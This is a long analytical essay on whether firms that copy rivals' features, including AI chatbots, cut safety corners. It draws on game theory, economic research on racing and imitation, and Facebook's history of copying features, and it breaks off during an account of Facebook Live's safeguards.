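# Copying rivals' features and cutting safety corners: platform competition in AI

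## How copying a rival could weaken safeguards

One worry about technology companies is that a firm trying to match a rival will give up protections it would otherwise have kept. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) cites people who described an example at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They said that after a hackers' contest in 2023 showed Meta's chatbot to be better behaved but duller than its rivals', chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that his staff were playing it too safe, and the company loosened the bot's limits on sexual role-play. Meta denies that Zuckerberg resisted safeguards.

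The claim that copying a rival weakens safeguards depends on several steps. A rival ships a feature. Managers fear that users are about to move to a new kind of product, so they set an early launch date or accept a looser standard. The early date or looser standard then leads the firm to drop a safeguard, which makes harm more likely. Any of these steps may fail to lead to the next. For example, a firm can copy a feature without this fear, or launch early and still finish its tests.

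Feature imitation means building one's own version of a feature that a rival has already shipped. When Meta was planning chatbots like the one in Snapchat, Fortune (2023) gave several examples of its imitation, including Reels, which followed TikTok, and Threads, which followed Twitter. A platform shift is a change in the main product through which people use computers, such as the move from desktop machines to smartphones, and firms that adapt late may lose their users. Zuckerberg has said of AI that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be unfortunate but that building too slowly is the greater risk (Windows Central). His remark clearly expresses fear of a platform shift, but it is about spending, and a firm that spends more out of fear does not necessarily test less.

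A safeguard is a test, limit, control or staffing decision meant to prevent harm from a product. Corner-cutting means leaving out, shortening or loosening a safeguard that the firm's staff had asked for or its rules had required. Because the standard is the firm's own, an outsider's opinion that a product is dangerous does not show that the firm cut corners.

Safeguards weaken in three ways, and each leaves different evidence. A firm may shorten a test, for example by giving outside experts a week when the plan allowed a month, and the actual schedule will then differ from the planned one. It may never build a control such as an age check, in which case the evidence is a staff request that nobody acted on. Or it may respond to a rival's weaker limit by loosening one of its own that already works, which leaves an old rule and a new rule to compare. A firm can loosen a limit without any time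 pressure, because it may decide even after a long review that its chatbot refuses too much.

### Why a careful firm might cut corners

The usual explanation for this pressure is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither were selfish. Suppose two firms are building the same AI feature for a market worth 10 units of profit. They get 5 each if they launch together, but if one launches first, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Shortening the safety test lets a firm launch sooner but costs it 2 units in expected lawsuits, repairs and lost reputation. Firm A's profit comes first in each cell.

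| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B shortens the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **Firm A shortens the test** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B tests fully, A earns 6 by shortening its own test and 5 by completing it. If B shortens its test, A earns 3 by shortening and 2 by completing. Shortening is better for A either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both firms shorten their tests and earn 3, when each could have earned 5 if both had tested fully. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If A alone returned to full testing, its payoff would fall from 3 to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form, which requires only that each player's payoffs for the four outcomes rank in this same order, whatever their sizes.

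The result depends on two quantities. The lateness penalty, L, is what a firm expects to lose by launching later. In the table it is 3 units, the difference between launching first and launching together (8 against 5), or between launching together and launching second (5 against 2). The second quantity, c, is the firm's own loss from a short test, here 2 units. A firm gains by shortening the test whenever L is greater than c. If stricter liability raises c to 4, full testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. It also disappears if launching first is worth only 1 extra unit.

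Fear of a platform shift raises L. Managers who think the first firm will take all 10 units and the second nothing put the penalty at 5, so even a c of 4 no longer deters them. Their belief has this effect even if it is wrong. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, concede in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that first-mover advantages do not always exist. A late entrant can free-ride on the leader's research, knows more about the market and faces more settled regulation. They present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

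A firm can also decline to build the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the game with an opt-out whose value lies between mutual selfishness and mutual cooperation. If opting out is worth 4 units here, two firms that both shorten their tests are no longer in equilibrium, because either would get 4 units instead of 3 by opting out. But a firm that believes a platform shift has begun cannot count on those 4 units, because its managers expect existing users to leave. Staying out then starts to look worse than launching a half-tested feature.

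The table fits feature imitation imperfectly because the copying firm moves after its rival. It has already lost the chance to be first, and must now consider how much each further month of delay will hurt it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race to the bottom in which one company reduces its testing to deploy sooner, others feel pressure to match the reduction, and all of them end up less safe in roughly the same relative positions. Feature imitation can instead start from a rival's well-tested product, and the follower can copy the safeguards along with the feature or learn from the rival's accidents.

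The cost c counts only the damage that comes back to the firm. The rest is an externality, a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Customers, courts and regulators normally make the manufacturer bear some of that cost. The three authors think these pressures are weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. But externalities lead to weak safeguards even when a firm has no rivals, so a missing safeguard is poor evidence of a race.

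### What the evidence supports

Experiments on the mechanism are scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people recruited online, each playing a company against one competitor. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. But Unsafe choices raised the chance that the winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

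Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing the 90 per cent ceiling chose Unsafe about as often as those facing the 60 per cent ceiling, and a separate measure of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The rival's previous move did predict them, in analyses the researchers devised afterwards. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Trailing players leaned towards Unsafe after rounds in which both had played Safe, but the estimate reached conventional significance only when the statistical model included each player's opening move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal. Every player had a rival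 throughout, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increased unsafe play, and unsafe choices put only the players at risk.

The evidence about companies is even more indirect. The broadest review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They treat competition as one part of a market failure. When harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has less reason to pay to prevent them, and one that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. They say only that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face" a disadvantage.

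Bengio and colleagues are right to be guarded, because the works they cite for these claims are mostly game-theory models, essays and literature reviews. Such works can show that the pressure is coherent and plausible, but they do not measure what happened to a company's tests after a rival's launch. Bengio and colleagues also find limited evidence that leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term, and they cite a study that found companies had kept earlier pledges unevenly. Outsiders can check little of this, since companies publish selectively and no standard external audit exists. Contrary to what a simple race story would predict, the same review reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, while competing hard with one another, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

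*The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a much stronger claim, that competitive pressure "systematically" undermines investment in safety wherever speed is decisive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one anonymous participant predicts, by analogy with the car and chemical industries, that firms will release models even when they understand internally that outsized harm is probable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not invariably reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome, and that its effects have to be established in each setting. The present evidence supports this more cautious position.

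### How to judge a case

Judging whether a firm weakened its safeguards to copy a rival depends mainly on three questions: whether the rival's feature came first; which named safeguard the firm dropped, shortened or loosened; and what ties that decision to the rival. Launch dates usually settle the order of events. Naming the safeguard is harder, because people often complain that a product was "rushed" without saying what was removed. Tying the decision to the rival is harder still, and the evidence for that tie falls into three grades of strength.

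A link is documented if internal records or direct witnesses show it, such as an email moving a launch date because of a competitor's announcement or testimony from someone who was in the room. It is alleged if a lawsuit or unnamed sources assert it, and inferred if timing alone suggests it. Based on the newspaper's account alone, the link in Meta's case is alleged, because the people who described the rebuke and its consequences did so anonymously.

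The grade applies only to the link between a safety lapse and a competitor. A company's own files might prove that it skipped a test, while the only evidence connecting the skipped test to a competitor is timing. Timing is especially weak evidence in a crowded market. If five companies release chatbots within a few months, four of them will have launched after a rival, whatever their reasons.

Safeguards can also be weak for reasons other than imitation, and anyone who blames imitation has to account for them. The pursuit of engagement is the hardest to separate from imitation, because these companies compete for attention. A company would want a product that holds users longer even if it had no competitors, so it matters whether the people who loosened a limit were discussing a usage target or another firm's product. Cost is easier to separate, because testing, careful data collection and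 research into social effects take money that a company may never recover, and a monopolist has the same motive to save it.

Some managers sincerely believe in free expression and would loosen limits even without a rival to copy. According to notes of a 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted to frame Meta's chatbot policy around "choice and non-censorship". The notes come from court filings that Reuters described and The Western Journal relayed. Such language is also a convenient way to justify a commercial decision.

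A firm may also build a safeguard that works poorly because of bad engineering. For instance, safety training sometimes fails when a user writes in a language that was rare in the model's training data. Such a failure counts as corner-cutting only if staff had called for a repair and the firm went ahead without it. Other risks are unforeseen. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as other models on standard benchmarks. A company that shipped such a model before anyone knew of the problem did not cut corners, however fast it was moving, unless it skipped a longer test that its own plan had called for and that would have caught the problem.

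## 1979 to 2025: what economics found about racing, copying and quality

Economists studied races between firms decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. They first modeled why firms hurry, and later studied whether being first is worth it. Researchers have also measured how competition affects quality in fields including protein science and car inspection, with mixed results.

### Races for a prize

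In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention, and the first to find it gains the exclusive right to sell it for some years. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled the race as a kind of lottery. Each firm decides at the start how much to spend on research, and spending more raises its chance of success in any month. That chance stays the same until a firm wins, so three years of fruitless work bring a firm no closer to the discovery. When more firms enter, each spends less, but the invention is likely to come sooner because more firms are looking for it.

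No firm can fall behind in this kind of race, so none has a reason to give up. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) also studied races without luck, in which a leader with even the smallest advantage can deter all its rivals. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues examined what determines whether firms compete to the end or quit at the start in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983).

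Their simplest example has two firms, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent on research. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both carried on to the end, each would expect a loss. Suppose firm A starts a day before firm B. A then reaches the point where it expects a profit from continuing, even against a rival, one day before B does. From then on A will never quit, so B, which still expects a loss, must drop out. Both firms can work this out in advance, so B drops out at the beginning, although its chance of winning would have been almost as good as A's.

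B may stay in the race if it can leapfrog, meaning jump from second place to first. Fudenberg and colleagues show this by splitting the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. B may get lucky with the preliminary invention and take the lead, and for some costs and odds that chance is enough to keep it competing. Secrecy has a similar effect, because a follower can speed up before the leader notices and responds. In these versions, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the others leave once one pulls far enough ahead.

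This qualifies the idea that fear of a rival makes firms careless. A firm with no hope of catching up should save its money, and the pressure to skip a test should be greatest on a firm that thinks it can still overtake its rival. A large platform copying a small company's feature often has good reason to think it can, because it already has the users. But we can learn little about safeguards from the patent models, because an invention in them either exists or does not, and no firm can win sooner by making a worse one. Launching an AI feature also doesn't normally stop rivals from selling their own versions, the way a patent might.

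### Moving early to avoid being second

Firms often race to adopt a technology that already exists. The technology gets cheaper over time, and each firm must choose when to start using it. A firm that adopts before its rival can profit at the rival's expense, but one that waits may pay less. The economist Jennifer Reinganum described this trade-off in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981). She assumed that firms commit to their adoption dates in advance, and found that they would adopt at different times.

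Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let firms watch each other and react. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first adopter would earn the most, 60 units, by adopting in month 12, and that the follower would earn 40. The follower would rather adopt in month 11 and earn 58 by being first. Its rival, expecting this, would move in month 10, and so on. This stops at the month when going first earns only 40, say month 5. One firm adopts then, the other follows later, and both earn 40, because adopting too early has eliminated the first adopter's 20-unit advantage.

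Economists use the term "preemption" for moving early to stop a rival from being first. Fudenberg and Tirole show that the threat of preemption equalises profits between two firms, though not in general among more than two. They also show that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt a new technology late, which is the best outcome they can share.

Preemption theory explains why a firm that fears being second moves earlier. In the adoption models, moving earlier means paying more for a technology than it would have cost later. A firm rushing to launch an AI feature could test it less, but it could also hire more testers. A firm that copies a rival's feature is already too late to be first, so the theory fits it best when several followers are competing to release the second version.

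### What lateness costs

Research on pioneers gives managers some reason to doubt that being late is ruinous. According to *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), the first firm in a market can learn the technology sooner and protect what it learns, take scarce resources such as the best locations, and win customers who later find it hard to switch. But a follower can free-ride on the pioneer's work, as Askell and colleagues also noted, and it may gain when technology changes and the older firm is slow to adapt. Established platforms that worry about a platform shift fear adapting too slowly.

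Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used publications from the time each market began to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Nearly half of the pioneers had failed, and pioneers' average market share was about 10 per cent. The firms that led these markets during their early growth did much better in the long run, and had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Earlier evidence had seemed to favour pioneers, but much of it came from surveys of surviving firms. These surveys left out the pioneers that had failed, and some of the survivors wrongly described themselves as the first.

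Those results may not hold for social platforms. Many of the categories were ordinary consumer goods without strong network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Unlike a new detergent, a new messaging app is less useful if its user's friends are on another one. A chatbot is somewhere in between, because it can be useful to its first user, but people may be reluctant to leave one that has stored their past conversations.

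In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein directly measured the penalty for finishing late, though among scientists. They studied teams that lost a race to publish in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The losers' projects were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers received 21 per cent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school. Scientists had estimated a much larger drop in citations, of 59 per cent, according to a passage of the same article quoted by iSchools, an association of information schools.

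So the loss the scientists feared was nearly three times the measured loss. Managers may judge the loss from being late better than biologists do, since they can study sales figures. But platform shifts are rare, and few managers have lived through enough of them to learn from their mistakes.

### Why firms copy

*Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) divides theories of imitation into those based on information and those based on rivalry. In the information theories, a firm copies a competitor's product because it takes the launch as evidence that customers want it. In the rivalry theories, a firm copies to keep level with a competitor or to make competition less fierce, and may do so even if it doubts the product is any good.

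These motives affect safeguards differently. A firm that copies for information has a reason to wait, because each month shows it more about what users like and how the feature goes wrong. But if it wrongly assumes that the rival tested the feature thoroughly, it will copy the rival's mistake even if nobody felt rushed. A firm that copies out of rivalry worries more about the imitation lag, the time between the rival's launch and its own, so it has a stronger reason to shorten a test. Company records can sometimes show which motive a firm had. Market research about what users want suggests information, while a launch date that moves whenever a competitor makes an announcement suggests rivalry.

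Large platforms have a further reason to copy. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) describes how a company that dominates one market can enter another by adding the second product's function to its own. One of its examples is Microsoft, which bundled a media player with Windows and took users from RealNetworks, an earlier leader in software for playing internet audio and video. People who already had a player had less reason to install another. Microsoft could overcome RealNetworks' network effects without a revolutionary product because it already had a relationship with many of the same users. Facebook had a similar advantage when it copied smaller social apps in the 2010s.

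Envelopment lets a large platform add a rival's feature late and still reach nearly everyone, so it loses less by being late. It therefore has less need to skip a test than its managers may suppose. Delay is riskier for a smaller firm, which may have only a short time to build a loyal following before the platform adds the same function. But a mistake by the platform can do more damage, because a feature released overnight to a billion users exposes far more people to any fault than the same feature in a start-up's product.

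### When skipping a test pays

A small chance of a platform shift can be enough to change a firm's decision about testing. Suppose a platform has 1,000 units of future profit at stake, and its managers see a 10 per cent chance that a shift has begun. If it has, delaying the firm's copy of a rival's feature in order to test it raises the chance of losing the whole stake by 20 percentage points. The lateness penalty is then:

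0.10 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 20 units

The test has a value too. It cuts the chance of a harm worth 200 units from 30 per cent to 10 per cent:

(0.30 − 0.10) × 200 = 40 units

Testing is worth 40 units to everyone together. If the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, testing is worth 10 units to the firm. The firm would have to give up 20 units to test, so it skips the test.

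If the delay adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of losing the stake, the penalty falls to 5 units. That is less than 10, so the firm tests. The table shows two other changes, each made separately to the original case.

| Case | Cost of delay to the firm | Value of testing to the firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 | 10 | Skip the test |
| Delay adds 5 points instead of 20 | 5 | 10 | Test |
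| Chance of a platform shift is 3% instead of 10% | 6 | 10 | Test |
| Firm bears three-quarters of the harm instead of a quarter | 20 | 30 | Test |

Skipping the test in the original case is bad for society even if the firm's 20 units count in full, because the test would have prevented 40 units of expected harm. The net loss is probably more than 20 units, since users who leave one firm usually go to another, which gains some of what the first loses.

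The firm skips the test because it faces a rival and bears only a quarter of the harm. It would test if it had no rival, or if it bore more than half the harm. The decision also depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check. A manager who puts the chance of a shift at 4 per cent will test, but one who puts it at 6 per cent will not. If the managers exaggerate the lateness penalty as much as the biologists exaggerated theirs, the real loss from delay is only about 7 units, and skipping the test is a mistake even from the shareholders' point of view.

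### Rushed science

Structural biology also provides the most detailed evidence that racing lowers quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) analysed 20,434 entries in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the structures they work out. To find a structure, a team grows a crystal of the protein, passes X-rays through it and adjusts a model until it fits the resulting pattern. The archive includes objective scores for how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them. Spending more time on the crystal or the model can improve these scores.

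Because Hill and Stein could not observe how worried each team was about rivals, they predicted how many citations a structure would attract from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were about 60 per cent more likely to be involved in a recorded race between teams. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

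Because promising proteins might be harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which reduced the estimated decline in quality by only about a tenth. Structural-genomics groups provided a better check. They have less reason to care about finishing first, because their mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The quality of their structures also declined as proteins became more promising, but less steeply than other teams' did. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition, and regard it as a conservative estimate.

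One of Hill and Stein's results fits less neatly, because structures that had been in a recorded race were almost exactly as good as the rest. Hill and Stein reply that a recorded race is a poor measure of competition, because scientists work in secret and respond to the rivals they imagine. This is plausible, and it agrees with the idea that fear matters more than the rival's real position. But it means the causal claim depends on the comparison with structural-genomics groups, on statistical methods that use a protein's characteristics as a proxy for competition, and on an experiment.

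In Hill and Stein's experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined they had early results for a project. Some, chosen at random, were told that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and the others that probably nobody was. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks. Their score on an index of six checks was 3.4 per cent lower, and the difference was 5 to 10 per cent for the most demanding checks, such as repeating the key experiments. A wider survey, with 8,237 responses across several sciences, gave broadly similar results.

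The biologists would have cut the time they spent by about a third but dropped hardly any of the named checks. If teams building AI products behave the same way, they could rush a launch and still complete nearly every safety test on their list, while spending far less time on each one. But the biologists were answering questions about imaginary projects, and they may not have wanted to admit that they would drop a check.

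Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again. They usually had to start with a new crystal, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The study supports the claim that fear of losing a race lowers quality, but the effect may be a different size for AI features. The scientists were competing for credit for a single discovery. A firm that copies a feature has already seen its rival's product, may still sell its own version, and can be sued if that version hurts someone.

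### Releasing early and patching later

Software is usually much easier to repair than a protein structure. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; final version 2006) presents a mathematical model of a firm that can release a product with bugs and fix them later. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand people or a million install it, so a firm can gain by releasing a buggier product early and fixing it once more people have bought it.

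The model only partly supports the worry about competition. In it, a monopolist releases a product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. With two competitors, the firm whose product customers value more releases earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs at first, but it also spends more on patching. Customers can still be better off, because they get the product sooner and receive better support.

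*Sell First, Fix Later* contains no measurements of real releases, so its relevance to AI depends on how well its assumptions fit. They fit very well in one respect, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the chatbot's behaviour for every user within hours, without anyone installing an update. But a patch can only prevent future harm. It cannot recover a private conversation that has leaked or undo bad medical advice that somebody has followed. The case for fixing problems later is also weaker when the company does not know how to fix them, and retraining a model to stop one kind of bad answer is less predictable than correcting a line of code.

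In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) measured quality by how long vendors took to release security patches. Different companies' products often share a flaw, for instance because they contain the same code, and the number of companies affected varies from one flaw to the next. They could therefore compare how quickly vendors released patches when more or fewer other companies shared the flaw. Competition sped up patching, and vendors responded both to direct rivals with the same flaw and to companies in other markets that shared it.

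This evidence goes against the claim that competition weakens safeguards, at least for repairs after launch. A likely reason is that once one company fixes a flaw, its rivals' customers can ask why they are still waiting, and attackers may learn from the patch how to exploit the unpatched products. AI features are in a similar position when a researcher publishes a weakness that affects several companies' models. The pressure to patch quickly should be weaker where each company's failures are private or hard to compare. Fast patching also doesn't show how much a company tested before release, when a firm copying a rival is most likely to hurry.

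Even for security patches, the effect of competition can vary by market. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied web browsers, which are free and funded by advertising. More concentrated markets were associated with faster patches, so less competition appeared to help. Many consumer AI features resemble browsers more than paid business software, because users pay nothing and may not notice how well the company maintains the product.

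### When customers want the weaker safeguard

Competition can also weaken a safeguard that customers dislike. A clear example comes from New York State, where the law requires car emissions tests and licensed private garages carry them out. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state sets the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that ought to fail. An owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, which could cost the garage repair work worth far more than the test.

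On average 93 per cent of cars passed. After adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, among other things, Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, equal to a little over 1 per cent of failures. They estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. They think these passes caused disproportionate pollution, because a small share of very dirty cars produces much of the total pollution.

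Several comparisons make two other explanations for the higher pass rates less likely: that cars in areas with many garages differed in some way the data did not capture, or that nearby garages taught each other how to cheat. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when more garages were nearby. Competition had a clear effect on cars from the model years 1996 to 2000, whose test was easier to manipulate, and almost none on newer cars. It also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

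New garages responded most to competition. Each nearby competitor raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with about 0.07 for an established one, although new garages without competitors were stricter than average. The researchers suggest that newcomers needed customers quickly and could not attract them with a low introductory price. They warn that the results do not definitively prove cause, because garages choose where to open and may choose places that have something else in common.

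The study supports the claim that competition can erode a safeguard, and the garages' business resembles free AI services in several ways. A company that charges nothing cannot win users by cutting its price, so it has to compete on what the product does. Some users will prefer a chatbot that refuses less, and part of the harm from its answers may fall on other people, as with exhaust fumes. The comparison fits decisions to loosen a limit better than it fits rushed launches, because the garages gained from being lenient, not early. The study also concerns an illegal act that inspectors can punish, whereas many of an AI company's limits are its own rules, which it may be free to change.

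Wider evidence on corporate misconduct points the other way. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports from a study of companies that product competition deters wrongdoing. Firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and to have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only when they faced competition, presumably because customers could then switch to a rival.

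Both findings can be true. Customers can punish a company for misconduct that they learn about and disapprove of, but a driver who wants to keep an old car on the road doesn't want to punish a lenient garage. The effect of competition on an AI feature's safety therefore depends largely on the safeguard. Competition may well encourage a company to protect its users' passwords, since they will be angry if it fails. It is less likely to preserve a limit that annoys users and mainly benefits other people, or a long pre-launch test that users never hear about.

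## 2011 to 2021: social platforms copy one another

Social media companies copied one another's features throughout the 2010s. Congress and the courts have since published many of the executives' private messages, so the evidence of copying is unusually good. Much less is public about how the companies kept the copied features safe. The most detailed accounts are of Facebook Live, which reached users worldwide in 2016, and Twitter Spaces, which opened in 2021.

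### What Facebook's executives wrote

On 30 March 2012, Zuckerberg emailed his senior staff about a meeting with the founders of Renren, a Chinese social network. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails reproduces the exchange in its post *Mark Zuckerberg*. Zuckerberg wrote that Chinese companies cloned products quickly, and that the clones started out worse than the originals but tended to catch up. Renren already had its own versions of Pinterest and Tumblr. Facebook seemed very slow to him by comparison. He thought that if it moved faster, it might build more such features itself and "prevent our competitors from getting footholds".

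A colleague, whose name the published copy omits, replied that copying was much faster than inventing. A copier doesn't have to run the hundreds of experiments behind a finished design or build the products that fail. The colleague warned that cloning could hurt Facebook's reputation and scare the outside developers who built on its platform, but mentioned no danger to users. Another colleague wanted Facebook to be "far more aggressive and nimble" in copying, but thought it should change only the outer layer of the product quickly, while changing the foundations slowly and having every team follow the same privacy model.

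Mike Schroepfer, who ran engineering, said he was a fan of "fast-follow". He listed five earlier projects, including the friend lists and Subscribe button that Facebook had introduced in 2011, and wrote that some of them were direct responses to competitors. His ideas for speeding up included hiring more engineers, cancelling a large project and relaxing internal "taxes" such as growth, revenue and legal. The last idea was the closest the executives came to proposing that speed should override a safeguard, but Schroepfer named no particular check, and nothing in the exchange shows that anyone acted on it.

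Platforms can copy a rival's feature quickly because its buttons and screens are visible to anyone. A follower can in principle copy the safeguards too, but because it can't see the rival's moderators, detection software or complaint records, it has to build most of them itself, and copying the design doesn't shorten that work.

The House antitrust subcommittee released the emails in connection with a hearing on 29 July 2020, according to The Zuckerberg Files, an archive of Zuckerberg's public statements. In the House transcript, Representative Pramila Jayapal quoted another 2012 reply, in which Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, wrote that it was "better to do more and move faster", especially if that stopped competitors from taking users. Jayapal asked how many competitors Facebook had copied since then. Zuckerberg said he didn't know, but acknowledged that Facebook had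 "adapted features that others have led in", as others had done with Facebook's. She also asked whether he had threatened to clone Instagram and Snapchat while trying to buy them. He denied threatening Instagram and said he didn't remember the conversations with Snapchat. Her questions were about market power, and she did not ask whether the copies were safe.

### How long the copies took

Snapchat popularised Stories, collections of photos and short clips that disappear after 24 hours. After failing to buy Snapchat, Facebook released its own version, as Abril (2021) recounts in *What antitrust investigation?*. It launched the feature first on Instagram, which it had bought in 2012. The table compares the imitation lags for Stories and three later features.

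| Feature | Rival's launch | Copy's launch | Imitation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Snapchat, October 2013 | Instagram, August 2016 | 34 months |
| Live video | Meerkat, March 2015 | Facebook Live, August 2015 for celebrities and April 2016 worldwide | 5 months, then 13 |
| Short video | TikTok, 2018 in the United States | Reels, August 2020 on Instagram and 2021 on Facebook | About 2 years, then 3 |
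| Audio rooms | Clubhouse, March 2020 | Twitter Spaces, May 2021 | 14 months |

Some of these dates are debatable. Abril, using figures from the analytics company Apptopia, puts Clubhouse's debut in September 2020, which would shorten Twitter's lag to eight months. Facebook also copied Clubhouse, opening its own audio rooms in the United States in June 2021. A lag also doesn't measure how long engineers spent on the copy. Facebook had started work on live video before Meerkat launched, and Twitter did most of the work on Spaces in the last few months of its 14-month lag.

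### Facebook Live

Facebook Live lets people broadcast video from their phones to other Facebook users. Vadim Lavrusik, its product manager, had wanted to build such a feature for years. In Contently's *The Untold Story of Facebook Live* (2016), he recalled that executives gave him a single engineer in autumn 2014. The live-streaming app Meerkat launched the following March, and Twitter released a similar app, Periscope, the same month. Lavrusik's colleagues doubted that Facebook could compete with the two apps, and he replied that Facebook had far more users.

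Facebook released Live to celebrities on 5 August 2015 and began opening it to ordinary users that December. On average, people watched live streams three times as long as other videos and commented ten times as much. According to BuzzFeed News' *Why Facebook And Mark Zuckerberg Went All In On Live Video*, managers told Zuckerberg in February 2016 how fast Live was growing, and he asked why the company wasn't putting more people on it. The team soon grew from about a dozen to more than 100. They dropped their other projects, which Facebook calls a "lockdown", and had about two months before a conference in April. The new version had floating reactions and a map of current broadcasts, both of which Periscope already had.

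Executives described the rush on the record, but its cause is less certain. They told BuzzFeed News that Live's own growth had prompted it. Cynopsis, a trade newsletter that summarised a 2017 Wall Street Journal investigation, attributes the rush to the loss of younger users to Snapchat. Both accounts could be true. Zuckerberg told BuzzFeed News that Live was especially popular with teenagers and young people, and a company losing them to a rival would have had more reason to hurry.

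People soon used Live to broadcast violence. The Journal counted at least 50 violent acts in about a year, including murders, suicides and the beating of a mentally disabled teenager in Chicago, according to a summary in the Benton Institute's *Facebook, Rushing Into Live Video, Wasn't Ready for Its Dark Side*. Fortune (2017) reported that BuzzFeed News had counted at least 45 since December 2015. Journalists could count only the cases they heard about, and these were a tiny share of all Live broadcasts, which eventually passed 3.5 billion, a Facebook employee told Streaming Media.

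Blocking all violent broadcasts would have suppressed some evidence of great public interest, such as Diamond Reynolds's July 2016 stream of the aftermath of the police shooting of her fiancé, Philando Castile. Facebook took the video down for a time, which it blamed on a technical glitch, and then restored it with a warning. In another notorious case, the 2017 killing of a 74-year-old man in Cleveland, the killer uploaded a recording rather than broadcasting live, as Fortune (2017) pointed out in correcting early news reports.

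Facebook had safeguards. In a statement that Fortune (2016) dates to July 2016, three months after the worldwide launch, Facebook said viewers could report a stream while it was running, a team was on call day and night to respond, and a reviewer could cut the stream off. A single report was enough to send a video to a reviewer, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Explains Censorship Policy for Live Video*. Facebook also monitored popular streams, even if nobody had reported them, but the attack in Chicago stayed up for about half an hour, according to Vice.

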